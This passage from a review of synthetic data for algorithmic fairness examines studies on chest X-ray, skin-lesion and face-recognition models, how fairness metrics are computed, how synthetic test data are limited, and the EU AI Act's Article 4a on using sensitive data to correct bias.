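| CheXpert | 0.114 (0.096–0.133) | 0.085 (0.074–0.097) |
| NIH | 0.210 (0.164–0.256) | 0.168 (0.153–0.184) |
| PadChest | 0.295 (0.259–0.331) | 0.315 (0.287–0.342) |

The intervals overlap in every row, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the estimates is larger than chance would explain. On CheXpert, the gap for sex and age fell by 0.029, with a standard error of about 0.011 if the two estimates are treated as independent, so this reduction is probably real. The gap for sex and race fell by 0.013 with a standard error of about 0.015, so the reported 25 percent reduction could easily be chance.

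The evidence that most groups gained is much stronger. On MIMIC, AUROC rose in seven of the eight groups defined by sex and race, but the gap between groups stayed the same. The change for the eighth group, Asian women, was not statistically significant, though the test set included only 166 images of them. On PadChest, all eight groups defined by sex and age gained, but the gap between them appeared to widen. Moroianu and colleagues write that improving performance for all groups reduces fairness gaps, but their figures show that it does not always do so.

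They found a more consistent improvement in underdiagnosis, which occurs when a classifier reports "no finding" for a patient who has one. The gap between the highest and lowest group underdiagnosis rates fell in all six comparisons, by 15 to 23 percent. The intervals did not overlap in two comparisons, both for sex and age. In those, the gap fell from 43.4 to 34.6 percentage points on CheXpert and from 60.3 to a still large 49.0 points on PadChest, the Spanish dataset.

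Some of the reduction may come from different cutoffs, because the researchers chose one separately for each classifier. A classifier that declares fewer patients healthy will miss fewer sick people in every group, which often narrows the gap between groups. The classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps for sex and age, although they ranked patients less accurately than those trained in two stages.

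*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both higher accuracy and smaller gaps, but its evidence is weaker. Its main fairness table compares two classifiers trained with synthetic images against five other models, so the differences may come from the models' designs. One classifier's AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.902 on a test set of synthetic X-rays, but only from 0.818 to 0.841 on real CheXpert images. All three real collections used for testing also supplied training images, so the study does not show how the classifiers would perform at a new hospital.

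### Disease on dark skin

An accurate generator has to show how a disease looks on dark skin, not just darken the skin in a photograph. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin, for example, can look purple or brown on dark skin. A generator that learned a disease mostly from patients with pale skin may produce a convincing image of a dark-skinned patient with the wrong signs of disease.

The skin study by Ktena and colleagues provides little evidence on this point. Even the most balanced version of its training data contained only 103 photographs labelled dark brown skin and 4 labelled black. The preprint reports that synthetic images maintained or improved fairness across skin tones, but only on the US test set, which had 52 photographs labelled dark brown and 20 labelled black.

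Three dermatologists each rated 488 synthetic images of eight conditions and considered half the images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the condition the generator was asked to depict 56 percent of the time, similar to the 54 percent that dermatologists achieved on real photographs of the same conditions. But the preprint does not separate these results by skin tone, so the overall score could look good even if the generator depicted eczema well on pale skin and badly on dark skin.

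Wang, Chung and colleagues, in *From Majority to Minority*, tested their method on real photographs of dark skin. They used seven conditions from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection whose labels include skin type, and compared the two lightest types with the two darkest. They tuned Stable Diffusion on images of these conditions, then used it to redraw real photographs from the training set, with prompts naming the disease and skin type. They made five synthetic images from each real photograph.

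The next table shows the classifiers' accuracy on 291 real photographs of dark skin. All of them trained on 1,228 photographs of light skin, and some also trained on 56 of dark skin.

| Classifier | No dark skin, real only | No dark skin, with synthetic | 56 dark skin, real only | 56 dark skin, with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.6% | 58.1% | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 56.5% | 50.3% | 61.3% |
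| ViT-B-16 | 57.7% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

Synthetic pictures helped in every case, even when the training set contained no pictures of dark skin. Stable Diffusion may have learned something about how dark skin looks from its earlier training on web images. But for two of the three classifiers, adding 56 real photographs of dark skin helped more than adding 6,140 synthetic pictures. The synthetic pictures also helped more once those real photographs were available, with their contribution rising from 2.5 to 4.9 points for VGG-16 and from 3.3 to 9.2 for ViT-B-16. The classifier could learn directly from the real photographs, which also gave the generator better source material.

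These tests show that the images were useful, but not that they were medically correct. A classifier could learn the shape and texture of a lesion from an image with the wrong colors. Wang and colleagues used every image they generated and report no review by dermatologists.

The main results cover only dark skin, so they also don't measure whether the accuracy gap between light and dark skin narrowed. In a smaller comparison, a classifier trained entirely on synthetic pictures correctly classified 79.6 percent of 56 dark-skin photographs and 53.6 percent of 56 light-skin ones. Raising accuracy only on dark skin would have widened that gap.

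## Balanced synthetic faces for training face recognition

A face recognition system has to tell apart people who were not in its training data. To work well for a small group, it has to learn from many members of that group, and extra photographs of the same few people are a poor substitute. Generators can invent any number of new people and, in principle, any demographic mix. Developers also have a legal reason to use them, because most large training collections consist of photographs copied from the web without consent. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 real collections that were once public, 10 of which are no longer available from the people who released them.

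### How face verification works

Face verification software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A neural network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that defines a direction in space. The software measures the similarity of the two embeddings as the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If the similarity is above a cutoff, the software accepts the pair as a match. A false match occurs when the software accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of the same person.

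The training data consist of folders, each with photographs of one person, or identity. A common training method called CosFace gives every identity its own direction and minimizes, for each photograph,

−log [ e^(s(cos θ − m)) / (e^(s(cos θ − m)) + Σ e^(s cos θⱼ)) ]

Here θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the direction of the right identity, and the θⱼ are its angles to all the other identities. The constant s, typically 64, sets the scale. The margin m, typically 0.35, makes the task harder because it is subtracted from the photograph's similarity to the right identity. A similarity of 0.60 counts as 0.25, so training keeps adjusting the network until every other identity scores well below 0.25. After training, the developer discards the identities' directions and keeps the network that produces the embeddings.

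If a training set contains few African women, the network gets little practice in telling their faces apart, and it may later give two different women similar embeddings. Training also requires varied photographs of each person. If all of one person's photographs have the same pose and lighting, the network can learn to identify the person by those instead of by the face, and may then fail to match a passport photograph with a snapshot taken outdoors ten years later.

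Researchers usually measure differences in accuracy between racial groups on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a collection of real photographs in four groups that its creators call African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Half of the test pairs in each group show the same person, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. All the results below come from tests on real photographs, although generated faces can also serve as test data.

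### Balancing three generators

Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, tested whether balanced synthetic faces make recognition more accurate and more equal. They used three generators, each of which had already produced about 10,000 identities. ExFaceGAN is a generative adversarial network, and DCFace and IDiff-Face are diffusion models. A classifier trained to recognize ethnicity sorted the identities:

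| Generator | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExFaceGAN | 141 | 1,668 | 6,218 | 1,973 |
| DCFace | 252 | 571 | 8,290 | 887 |
| IDiff-Face | 580 | 915 | 7,464 | 1,090 |

The researchers wanted 1,250 identities per group from each generator. For DCFace, they kept the 252 African identities and generated 998 more, using the same classifier to guide the process. At DCFace's original rate, getting that many more would have required generating about 40,000 identities. The researchers did not train the generators further, so most of the new African faces came from models that had rarely produced them.

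They then trained recognizers on 10,000 identities at a time. Three training sets combined 5,000 balanced synthetic identities with 5,000 balanced real ones from a collection called BUPT-Balancedface. For comparison, they used 10,000 balanced real identities from the same collection, and CASIA-WebFace, a real collection of similar size that is 63 percent Caucasian and 7 percent African. The table shows accuracy on RFW in percent:

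| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, balanced | 72.68 | 75.93 | 79.35 | 79.15 |
| Real, CASIA-WebFace | 87.45 | 86.31 | 93.95 | 89.45 |
| Half real, half ExFaceGAN | 73.08 | 76.10 | 79.73 | 77.50 |
| Half real, half DCFace | 78.58 | 79.96 | 86.38 | 83.61 |
| Half real, half IDiff-Face | 79.48 | 82.00 | 85.83 | 83.81 |

Replacing half of the balanced real identities with IDiff-Face ones raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points in every group. Using ExFaceGAN identities instead barely changed accuracy, except on Indian faces, where it fell. But training on CASIA-WebFace gave the highest accuracy for all four groups, even though it has only about 740 African identities, compared with 2,500 in the balanced real set. The recognizer trained on the balanced real set was also much weaker on general tests, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

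### One set of results, several verdicts

Atzori and colleagues measure fairness by the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies and by the skewed error ratio, which they define as the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. For the balanced real data, the error rates range from 20.65 percent for Caucasian faces to 27.32 percent for African faces, so the ratio should be 1.32. They report 1.09, which is the ratio of the accuracies (79.35 / 72.68). Their other reported ratios also match the ratios of accuracies.

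The mistake matters because a ratio of accuracies hardly moves when accuracy is high. If a system is right for 99 percent of one group and 98 percent of another, the ratio of accuracies is 1.01, although the second group suffers twice as many errors. Recomputing the ratios from the group accuracies changes the ranking:

| Training data | Standard deviation | Ratio as reported | Ratio of errors | Worst group's accuracy |
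|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, balanced | 2.72 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 72.68% |
| Real, CASIA-WebFace | 2.91 | 1.08 | 2.26 | 86.31% |
| Half real, half ExFaceGAN | 2.41 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 73.08% |
| Half real, half DCFace | 3.06 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 78.58% |
| Half real, half IDiff-Face | 2.33 | 1.07 | 1.45 | 79.48% |

The IDiff-Face mix is the fairest by standard deviation and by the reported ratio. The balanced real data are the fairest by the ratio of errors, and the IDiff-Face mix is clearly less fair on that measure. CASIA-WebFace has by far the highest accuracy for the worst-served group, although its ratio of errors is the worst of the five.

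The standard deviation and the ratio moved in opposite directions because the mix helped all groups by similar amounts. Compared with the balanced real data, it raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on African faces and 6.5 on Caucasian faces, so the standard deviation fell. The ratio rose because Caucasian faces had fewer errors to begin with, and the mix removed 31 percent of them, compared with 25 percent of the errors on African faces.

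The ratio of errors is informative only alongside the accuracy for each group, because a bad recognizer can also have a low ratio. Random guessing would give a perfect ratio of 1. Training on balanced ExFaceGAN identities alone gave a ratio of 1.24, lower than any in the table, but accuracy on African faces was only 58 percent. Very good recognizers tend to have high ratios. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that training on WebFace4M, a collection of four million real images, gave error rates of 2.90 percent on Asian faces and 1.02 percent on Caucasian faces. That is a ratio of 2.84, but accuracy was far higher for every group than with any of the mixes.

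The improvement in standard deviation is also fragile. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 6.67 points with balanced real data to 6.35 with the IDiff-Face mix, and chance could easily produce a difference that small in a test with several thousand pairs per group. When the researchers added random distortions to the training images, accuracy on African faces with this mix fell from 79.5 to 76.7 percent, and the standard deviation rose to 3.34, slightly above the 3.21 for balanced real data. Atzori and colleagues write in their abstract that fairness stayed the same or got worse in nearly all the mixes, but in their conclusion they present the IDiff-Face mix as evidence that mixing can make a recognizer fairer.

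### Why equal counts are not enough

The recognizers trained only on synthetic faces show more clearly that balancing the number of identities did not equalize accuracy. With 1,250 DCFace identities in each group, accuracy was 82.2 percent on Caucasian faces and 70.0 percent on African faces, a gap of 12 points. With 5,000 balanced real identities, the gap was 7 points. Training on DCFace identities instead of real ones raised accuracy by 6.8 points on Caucasian faces but by only 1.9 on African faces.

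Wrong labels are one possible reason. Suppose a generator produces 200 African faces among 10,000, and a classifier recognizes 190 of them but also labels 1 percent of the other 9,800 as African. About a third of the 288 faces it labels African will be wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99 percent of the time. If a developer uses it to fill a quota of 1,250 African faces, more than 400 will belong to other groups. Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues (2024) found in *VariFace* that the classifiers used for this purpose perform poorly on minority groups. To correct for this, they labeled each face with CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and then replaced that label with the most common one among the 50 most similar faces.

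Even correctly labelled identities may look too much alike. Yeung and colleagues measure variety with the Vendi score, which works as an effective number of different faces. It starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of faces. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of this table, scaled so that they add up to 1, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1,250 for 1,250 completely different faces and 1 for 1,250 copies of one face. If a generator has produced 250 different faces in five near-identical copies each, the score is about 250, even though the dataset has 1,250 folders. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work that reported such duplication on a large scale, with the generator behind SynFace, a set of 10,000 identities, able to produce no more than 500 distinct people.

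Synthetic identities from rare groups are especially likely to be too similar to one another. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, trained a generator of identities on about 50,000 real face embeddings and used it to produce almost exactly equal numbers of each age, sex and race. But the identities that were unusually close to their nearest neighbors came from combinations of labels that had been particularly rare in the training data. The researchers removed identities that were too similar, along with faulty images. This increased variety, but it left only 15,000 of 28,000 identities and made the age groups less equal.

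Prompting for demographic balance can even reduce variety among the faces. In the same study, Flux.2, a recent text-to-image model, produced 1,000 faces with a very uneven mix of ages, sexes and races when given a generic prompt. Prompts that named each group in turn made the mix much more equal, but the average distance from each face to its nearest neighbor fell from 0.257 to 0.201, perhaps because the model tends to produce a standard face for each description. The researchers' own generator averaged 0.751.

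A folder meant to show one person can also contain photographs of different people. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh et al., 2025) compared five synthetic sets with CASIA-WebFace. The synthetic photographs varied about as much in lighting, age, pose and similar features, but identity was less consistent within each folder. In some folders, the apparent sex or race changed from one picture to the next. A folder counted as one African woman may therefore contain pictures of somebody else, which teaches the recognizer to treat different people as the same.

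Developers can use an existing recognizer to check whether synthetic images show the identities they are meant to show. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used one trained on real faces to compare pairs of images from 16 synthetic sets. For GANDiffFace, a cutoff that matched 1 percent of pairs labeled as different people rejected 90 percent of pairs labeled as the same person. For the set made with Vec2Face, the predecessor of Vec2Face+, the corresponding cutoff rejected less than 1 percent of same-person pairs. These figures cover whole sets, so a small group could do much worse without noticeably changing them. A recognizer that is poor at telling African faces apart may also mistake distinct African identities for duplicates.

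Too much separation between identities may also do harm. Real collections include siblings and other relatives, while many synthetic ones exclude any identity that resembles another too closely. Wu and colleagues tested recognizers on identical twins. Only one of 11 synthetic training sets gave an accuracy above 50 percent, at 50.15 percent, while the real datasets CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M gave 54 and 64 percent. They suspect the synthetic sets did worse because they lack identities that look alike.

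### Do newer face sets treat groups more equally?

In their review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues collect RFW results for models trained on 12 synthetic datasets and three real ones. All 15 models did best on Caucasian faces. The three trained on real data did worst on Asian faces, while 10 of the 12 trained on synthetic data did worst on African faces. The datasets differ greatly in design and many had no demographic quotas, so the comparison doesn't test balancing. It does suggest that generators add a weakness of their own rather than only passing on the weaknesses of real collections.

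Average accuracy is no longer the main problem. Recognizers trained on VFace10K, a set of 10,000 identities that Wu and colleagues made with Vec2Face+, averaged 93.9 percent on five standard tests, compared with 94.8 percent for those trained on the real images of CASIA-WebFace. Larger versions, with 4 and 12 million images, gave slightly higher accuracy than CASIA-WebFace. However, the generator was trained on the four million real images of WebFace4M, far more than CASIA-WebFace contains.

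Error rates differed widely between demographic groups. Wu and colleagues used a test that balances pose, image quality and brightness across eight groups, and set the cutoff so that 10 percent of pairs showing different people would be accepted as matches. The recognizer trained on CASIA-WebFace missed 0.7 percent of true matches among Asian women and 0.2 percent among White women. With VFace10K, it missed 17.8 and 5.1 percent. On a second test, the gap between the best and worst groups was 5 points with CASIA-WebFace and more than 12 with VFace10K. Vec2Face+ draws its identities at random and sets no quotas for groups, so these results show that large gaps between groups can occur without balancing, even when average accuracy is close to that achieved with real data.

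VariFace provides the best evidence that balancing can help. Yeung and colleagues trained its generator on CASIA-WebFace, told it which race and gender to produce, and used the Vendi score to push each batch of faces apart. They also discarded faces that did not match the requested group. A second generator then made varied photographs of each person. The table shows accuracy on RFW in percent and the ratio of errors calculated from it:

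| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, 0.5 million images | 88.22 | 86.97 | 94.48 | 89.78 | 2.36 |
| VariFace, 0.5 million | 88.95 | 87.33 | 92.95 | 89.88 | 1.80 |
| Same size, race and gender not controlled | 86.50 | 83.65 | 93.55 | 89.12 | 2.53 |
| VariFace, 1.2 million | 91.30 | 90.08 | 94.45 | 91.72 | 1.79 |
| VariFace, 6 million | 93.63 | 91.80 | 95.90 | 93.32 | 2.00 |

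The third row isolates the effect of controlling race and gender. Without this control, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on Asian faces and 2.5 on African faces but rose by 0.6 on Caucasian faces. The average on general tests barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that average would not have noticed the benefit of the control.

At the same size as CASIA-WebFace, VariFace narrowed the accuracy gap between Caucasian and Asian faces from 7.5 to 5.6 points, but four fifths of this came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. With 1.2 million images, accuracy rose by about 3 points on African and Asian faces and 2 on Indian faces, and stayed the same on Caucasian faces. With 6 million, accuracy improved for every group, but the ratio of Asian to Caucasian errors rose again because errors fell by only 17 percent on Asian faces, which had the lowest accuracy, and by 26 percent on Caucasian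 faces.

Adding people seems to help the smaller groups more than adding images of each person. Yeung and colleagues also made a set of 500,000 images with 20 images each of 25,000 people, instead of 50 each of 10,000 people. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points on African, Asian and Indian faces and lowered it by 0.2 points on Caucasian faces.

VariFace is close to an internal source, since its face generators were trained only on the collection of real photographs that its synthetic faces were compared with. Its success is surprising because such sources have usually added little. The generators may smooth over chance features of the real photographs, and CLIP and the model that screened image quality added information from outside the collection. Yeung and colleagues have not released the images, so other researchers cannot easily examine where the gains came from.

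### Fair ratios at low accuracy

Karpukhin and colleagues also report much fairer recognition, using another definition of the skewed error ratio. They set the cutoff so that 0.1 percent of pairs showing different people pass, then divide each racial group's share of missed matches by the share missed overall. Averaged over five standard tests, the worst group's ratio was 1.10 for a recognizer trained on 500,000 of their SynthFaces images and 1.53 for one trained on a Vec2Face set. But the SynthFaces recognizer classified only 76.4 percent of pairs correctly on average, compared with 93.5 percent for the Vec2Face one. They attribute the lower accuracy to an earlier stage of training and add that balanced data may reduce accuracy on tests made up mostly of White faces.

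Such low accuracy limits how unequal the ratio can look. When half of the test pairs are true matches, accuracy at any cutoff is 1 minus the average of the two error rates. If the reported accuracy is close to the best that any cutoff could achieve, the share of missed matches at the strict cutoff must be at least

2 × (1 − accuracy) − 0.001

On CPLFW, a test with large differences in pose, the SynthFaces recognizer was 67.9 percent accurate, so it missed at least 64 percent of true matches. Because no group can miss more than 100 percent, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.56, which makes the reported value of 1.003 less impressive.

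On LFW, the easiest of the five tests, the same formula gives SynthFaces an overall miss rate of at least 17 percent. With a ratio of 1.20, its miss rate for the worst-served group was at least 21 percent. The Vec2Face recognizer had a ratio of 2.22, but its overall miss rate may have been as low as 1.3 percent, which would put the rate for its worst-served group at only about 3 percent. People in the worst-served group would probably be better off with the Vec2Face recognizer, even though it is less equal. The two recognizers had different network designs, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. Karpukhin and colleagues have shown that they can balance the labels of generated people, but they have not yet shown that doing so makes accurate recognition fairer.

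### One cutoff for everyone

Benchmark accuracy combines false matches and false non-matches, usually at a cutoff chosen to suit the test pairs. A deployed system applies one cutoff to everybody, so one group may suffer far more false matches than another. A false match can be the more serious error, for instance when police compare a surveillance picture with a list of suspects.

Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) measured false matches by group in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*. Their "synthetic" images are photographs of real people, shrunk and enlarged again to imitate distant cameras, so the faces are real and only the poor image quality is artificial. Recognizers trained on photographs that had been reduced to 28 pixels across did better on all six standard tests with sharp images than those trained on the originals.

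On sharp RFW photographs, with the cutoff fixed on a separate benchmark, the ordinary recognizer wrongly matched about 22 of 3,000 African pairs and 2 of 3,000 Caucasian pairs. The recognizer trained on shrunken photographs wrongly matched about 41 African pairs and no Caucasian pairs. At other image sizes and with milder shrinking, inequality between the groups sometimes rose and sometimes fell, so higher average accuracy did not consistently improve fairness. The Caucasian counts are too small for reliable ratios, but African faces had the most false matches in every comparison.

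### Real faces as the alternative

The experiments by Atzori and colleagues also let us compare adding generated people with adding real ones. Training on 5,000 balanced real identities gave 68.1 percent accuracy on African faces. Doubling the number of real identities raised it to 72.7 percent, while adding 5,000 generated identities from IDiff-Face raised it to 79.5 percent. On these figures alone, adding generated people looks more useful than adding real ones.

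The other real collection suggests a different explanation. A recognizer trained on an unbalanced set of just 5,000 identities from CASIA-WebFace, with no synthetic faces, reached 81.3 percent on African faces. It beat the best mix of 10,000 identities in every group except Asian faces, where it was 1.4 points behind. DCFace had learned from CASIA-WebFace how to vary the photographs of each person, and IDiff-Face relied on identity features from an existing recognizer. Both may therefore have added outside information that the balanced real collection lacked. Image generators have done this in other cases, where real pictures from their training data worked as well as the synthetic ones.

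Doubling CASIA-WebFace from 5,000 identities to the full set raised accuracy by about 6 points on African and Asian faces and 4 on Caucasian ones, even though most of the added people were Caucasian. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 9.2 to 7.6 points. None of these experiments added real people from the worst-served group alone, the most direct alternative to generating faces, so it is still unclear how many consenting volunteers from that group would help as much as a thousand generated faces.

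## Testing fairness without real people: synthetic test data and the EU AI Act

Developers often turn to synthetic data because they have too little data from a group to train on, and the same shortage can leave them without enough real people for a test. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because the developers who most need synthetic data are often the least able to find out whether it helped. They add that any other remedy for scarce data has the same problem. The problem is milder where a good test already exists. For example, developers who trained image generators on detailed captions written by another model could measure the improvement because public benchmarks already contained detailed prompts. The hospital in the earlier example has no such benchmark for its B patients.

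### How many real cases a test needs

Suppose a model detects 80 percent of returning B patients in a test with 100 real ones. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so the 95 percent interval is about 8 points either way. If the hospital generates 10,000 returning B patients and the model detects 80 percent of them too, the usual formula gives an interval of only 0.8 points either way. But that interval applies only to the model's performance on patients from the same generator. If the generator makes B's symptoms look more typical than they are, the model may detect only 70 percent of real cases, far below the interval's lower end of 79.2. A pollster who counts imputed answers as real ones gets the same false precision.

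To find out whether augmentation helped, the hospital has to compare the old and augmented models on the same real patients. Suppose that, out of every 100 returning B patients, the augmented model detects 7 that the old one missed and misses 2 that the old one detected, a gain of 5 points. With 100 real cases, the margin of error on that gain is about 6 points, so augmentation may have done nothing. With 300 cases, the margin falls to about 3 points and the gain is clear. This fits Kulynych and colleagues' view that hundreds of real cases may be enough for testing. But only 10 percent of B patients return, and B makes up 2 percent of all patients. To get 300 cases, the hospital would have to follow 3,000 B patients, or 150,000 patients if it did not seek out B patients.

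There is still an argument for testing on synthetic people. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) cites van Breugel and colleagues (2023), who found that tests on limited real data are unreliable and that synthetic test data allow a more detailed evaluation. With 20 real cases the standard error is 9 points, so a synthetic test that is wrong by 5 points would be closer to the truth than the real one more than half the time. But the hospital needs real cases to learn whether its synthetic test is wrong by 5 points or by 25.

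### What European law requires

European law requires some developers to consider synthetic data before they use sensitive real data. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. A developer who wants to compare a model's errors across ethnic groups therefore needs a legal ground for using people's ethnicity.

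Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, was meant to provide one. It would have let providers of high-risk AI systems (the organizations that develop them) use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if they could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data. The paragraph was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but on July 27 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it and moved the permission to a new Article 4a.

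Article 4a keeps the condition about synthetic data but also applies to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organizations that use a system. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from getting a service. According to the National Law Review, two European data protection bodies asked lawmakers in January 2026 to limit this use of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary. The final text sets that limit for every organization it covers.

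The permission already applies, but the duty to look for bias starts on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of other systems, to look for bias.

Under Article 4a, an organization that uses sensitive data must explain why they were strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same goal. The explanation goes in the records of personal data processing that data protection law already requires. The article does not require approval in advance, but data protection authorities can ask for the records. The organization must also restrict access to the data, not share them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions seem to prevent it from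 giving the data to an outside auditor, and they make it hard to keep a permanent test set for a small group.

Article 4a does not specify how to show that synthetic data would be inadequate. The obvious experiment is to run the same test on synthetic and real data, but this requires the real data the organization is trying to justify using. Making the synthetic data can raise the same legal question, because a hospital that trains a generator on its patients' ethnicity and health is already processing sensitive data.

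In practice, an organization that wants to show synthetic data is inadequate will probably have to argue from what its generator could have learned. If a hospital's records omit ethnicity, a generator trained only on them cannot have learned how symptoms differ between ethnic groups, so its synthetic patients can't be used to check whether the model serves those groups equally well. This argument is weaker for correcting bias than for detecting it, because synthetic training examples have sometimes improved a model's results for small groups in tests on real people.

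### Joining two incomplete files

Many organizations have no group labels at all. A bank may know each applicant's savings and occupation but not their race. Ramineni and colleagues propose to join the bank's file to another source that shares a column with it, such as a census table of occupation by race. For each synthetic person, the simplest version of their method picks an occupation, then draws savings and a loan outcome from the bank's applicants in that occupation, and race from the census figures for it:

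p(y, s, o, r) = p(o) × p(y, s | o) × p(r | o)

Here y is the loan outcome, s is savings, o is occupation and r is race. Neither source records both savings and race for the same person, so many different populations would fit the two files equally well. The formula selects one under the assumption that, within an occupation, race is unrelated to savings or repayment. Ramineni and colleagues acknowledge that the problem has no single solution without such an assumption.

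The assumption can hide much of the unfairness that the test is supposed to find. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and all of them would repay. Group A has 900 applicants, 630 in offices and 270 in manual jobs. Group B has 100, with 30 in offices and 70 in manual jobs. The table shows the share of applicants that the bank's model approves:

| Group and data | Office workers | Manual workers | All |
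|---|---|---|---|
| A, real | 90% | 60% | 81% |
| B, real | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| A, synthetic | 89% | 56% | 79% |
| B, synthetic | 89% | 56% | 66% |

The real gap is 32 points, but the gap in the synthetic data is only 13. The synthetic data reproduce B's disadvantage from having more of its members in manual jobs, but remove the 20-point gap within each occupation.

The two files alone are consistent with any approval rate for B from 0 to 100 percent. In each occupation, approvals and rejections each outnumber B's members, so the model could have approved or rejected everyone in B. Such bounds are widest for small groups. Ramineni and colleagues leave calculating bounds to future research.

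They tested their method on three public data sets, covering income, reoffending and credit risk. They split complete records into two files, rejoined them, and compared fairness measures on the synthetic records with those on held-back real records. One measure averages the gaps between groups in true positives and false positives. In the income data, the best synthetic versions came within 1 percentage point of the real value for sex and 0.3 points for race. The errors were larger for age, which they tested only in the credit data, a set of 1,000 records.

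These tests were easier than the bank's problem. In the reoffending data, the column that linked the two files was a risk score, which no census contains. In one of the two splits of the income data, it was family relationship, where values such as "husband" and "wife" also reveal sex. A bank whose data shares only occupation with a census has a much weaker link. The method may still find disparities that arise through the shared column, but a small gap in the synthetic data is little evidence that the real gap is small.

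### A benchmark of invented faces

When developers generate faces, they choose the group labels. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues, 2025) presents DIF-V, a test set built this way, with 27,780 pictures of 926 invented people. Four text-to-image models generated the original portraits, with about 115 people in each of eight racial groups. Other software then produced 30 versions of each person, including some that imitate identity card photographs.

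The researchers used DIF-V to test two well-known recognizers, ArcFace and FaceNet. They made the test difficult by choosing the two least similar pictures of each person, along with pictures of different people from the same group who looked as similar as possible. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Group | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| White | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 91.4 | 90.9 |
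| Latino | 91.0 | 89.2 |
| Black | 86.4 | 79.0 |
| Pacific Islander | 85.5 | 79.4 |
| Southeast Asian | 82.8 | 69.7 |
| East Asian | 77.7 | 63.0 |

The gap between White and East Asian faces is too large to be chance, and recognizers trained on real photographs also tend to do worst on Asian faces in tests with real people. But DIF-V cannot show how much of the gap comes from the recognizers and how much from the generators. The generators may make different people look too alike or change one person's face between pictures, as in synthetic training sets, and either fault would make even a fair recognizer fail. The choice of pairs adds to this problem, because the least similar of the 435 pairs formed by a person's thirty pictures is the one most likely to include a picture in which the generator failed to preserve the person's identity.

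The software that produced the different versions of each person relies on ArcFace to keep the face the same. This may give ArcFace an advantage in the test, where it beat FaceNet in all eight groups.

The benchmark also leaves out people whom generators draw badly. Baltsou and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 3.5 has trouble depicting albinism, vitiligo and Down syndrome. For DIF-V, they kept only descriptions that reliably produced the requested feature. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it excludes some of the people for whom a recognizer may be least reliable.

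### The charge of diversity-washing

In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) use the term "diversity-washing" for the false confidence that can result when developers diversify a data set with synthetic data. The set then contains the right number of faces from each group, but nobody has checked whether the system works for real members of those groups. They also warn that synthetic data separate a data set from the people it affects, which tends to shift power away from them. For example, a company that generates faces from a small group doesn't have to explain its project to members of that group or give them a chance to refuse, as it would if it recruited volunteers.

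Birhane, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, goes further in a talk about replacing human participants with synthetic data. She calls the claim that synthetic data can "augment diversity" conceptually flawed and says it has no empirical support. Her criticism is too strong if it includes training data, since synthetic pictures have improved diagnosis on real photographs of dark skin. It is more convincing for test data, because a developer may have nothing to check faulty test pictures against, whereas a test on real people can expose the damage from faulty training pictures.

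Defenders of synthetic tests reply that controlled pictures can separate causes that real photographs mix together. Suppose a face detector finds 98 percent of faces in good light and 90 percent in dim light, whatever the person's skin color. If 20 percent of the photographs of light-skinned people are dim and 60 percent of those of dark-skinned people are, the detector will find 96.4 percent of the light-skinned faces and 93.2 percent of the dark-skinned ones. A test on these real photographs would show a gap of about 3 points but wouldn't immediately reveal its cause. A developer could generate each face with several skin tones in the same light, find no gap, and conclude that the detector needs to work better in dim light.

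Baltsou and colleagues made such a comparison with DIF-V, testing the recognizers before and after restyling the pictures to look like identity cards from 23 countries. ArcFace's accuracy fell from 94.7 to 91.6 percent, while FaceNet's hardly changed. The invented people were the same in both tests, so the drop must come from the new style or from damage the editing software did to the faces.

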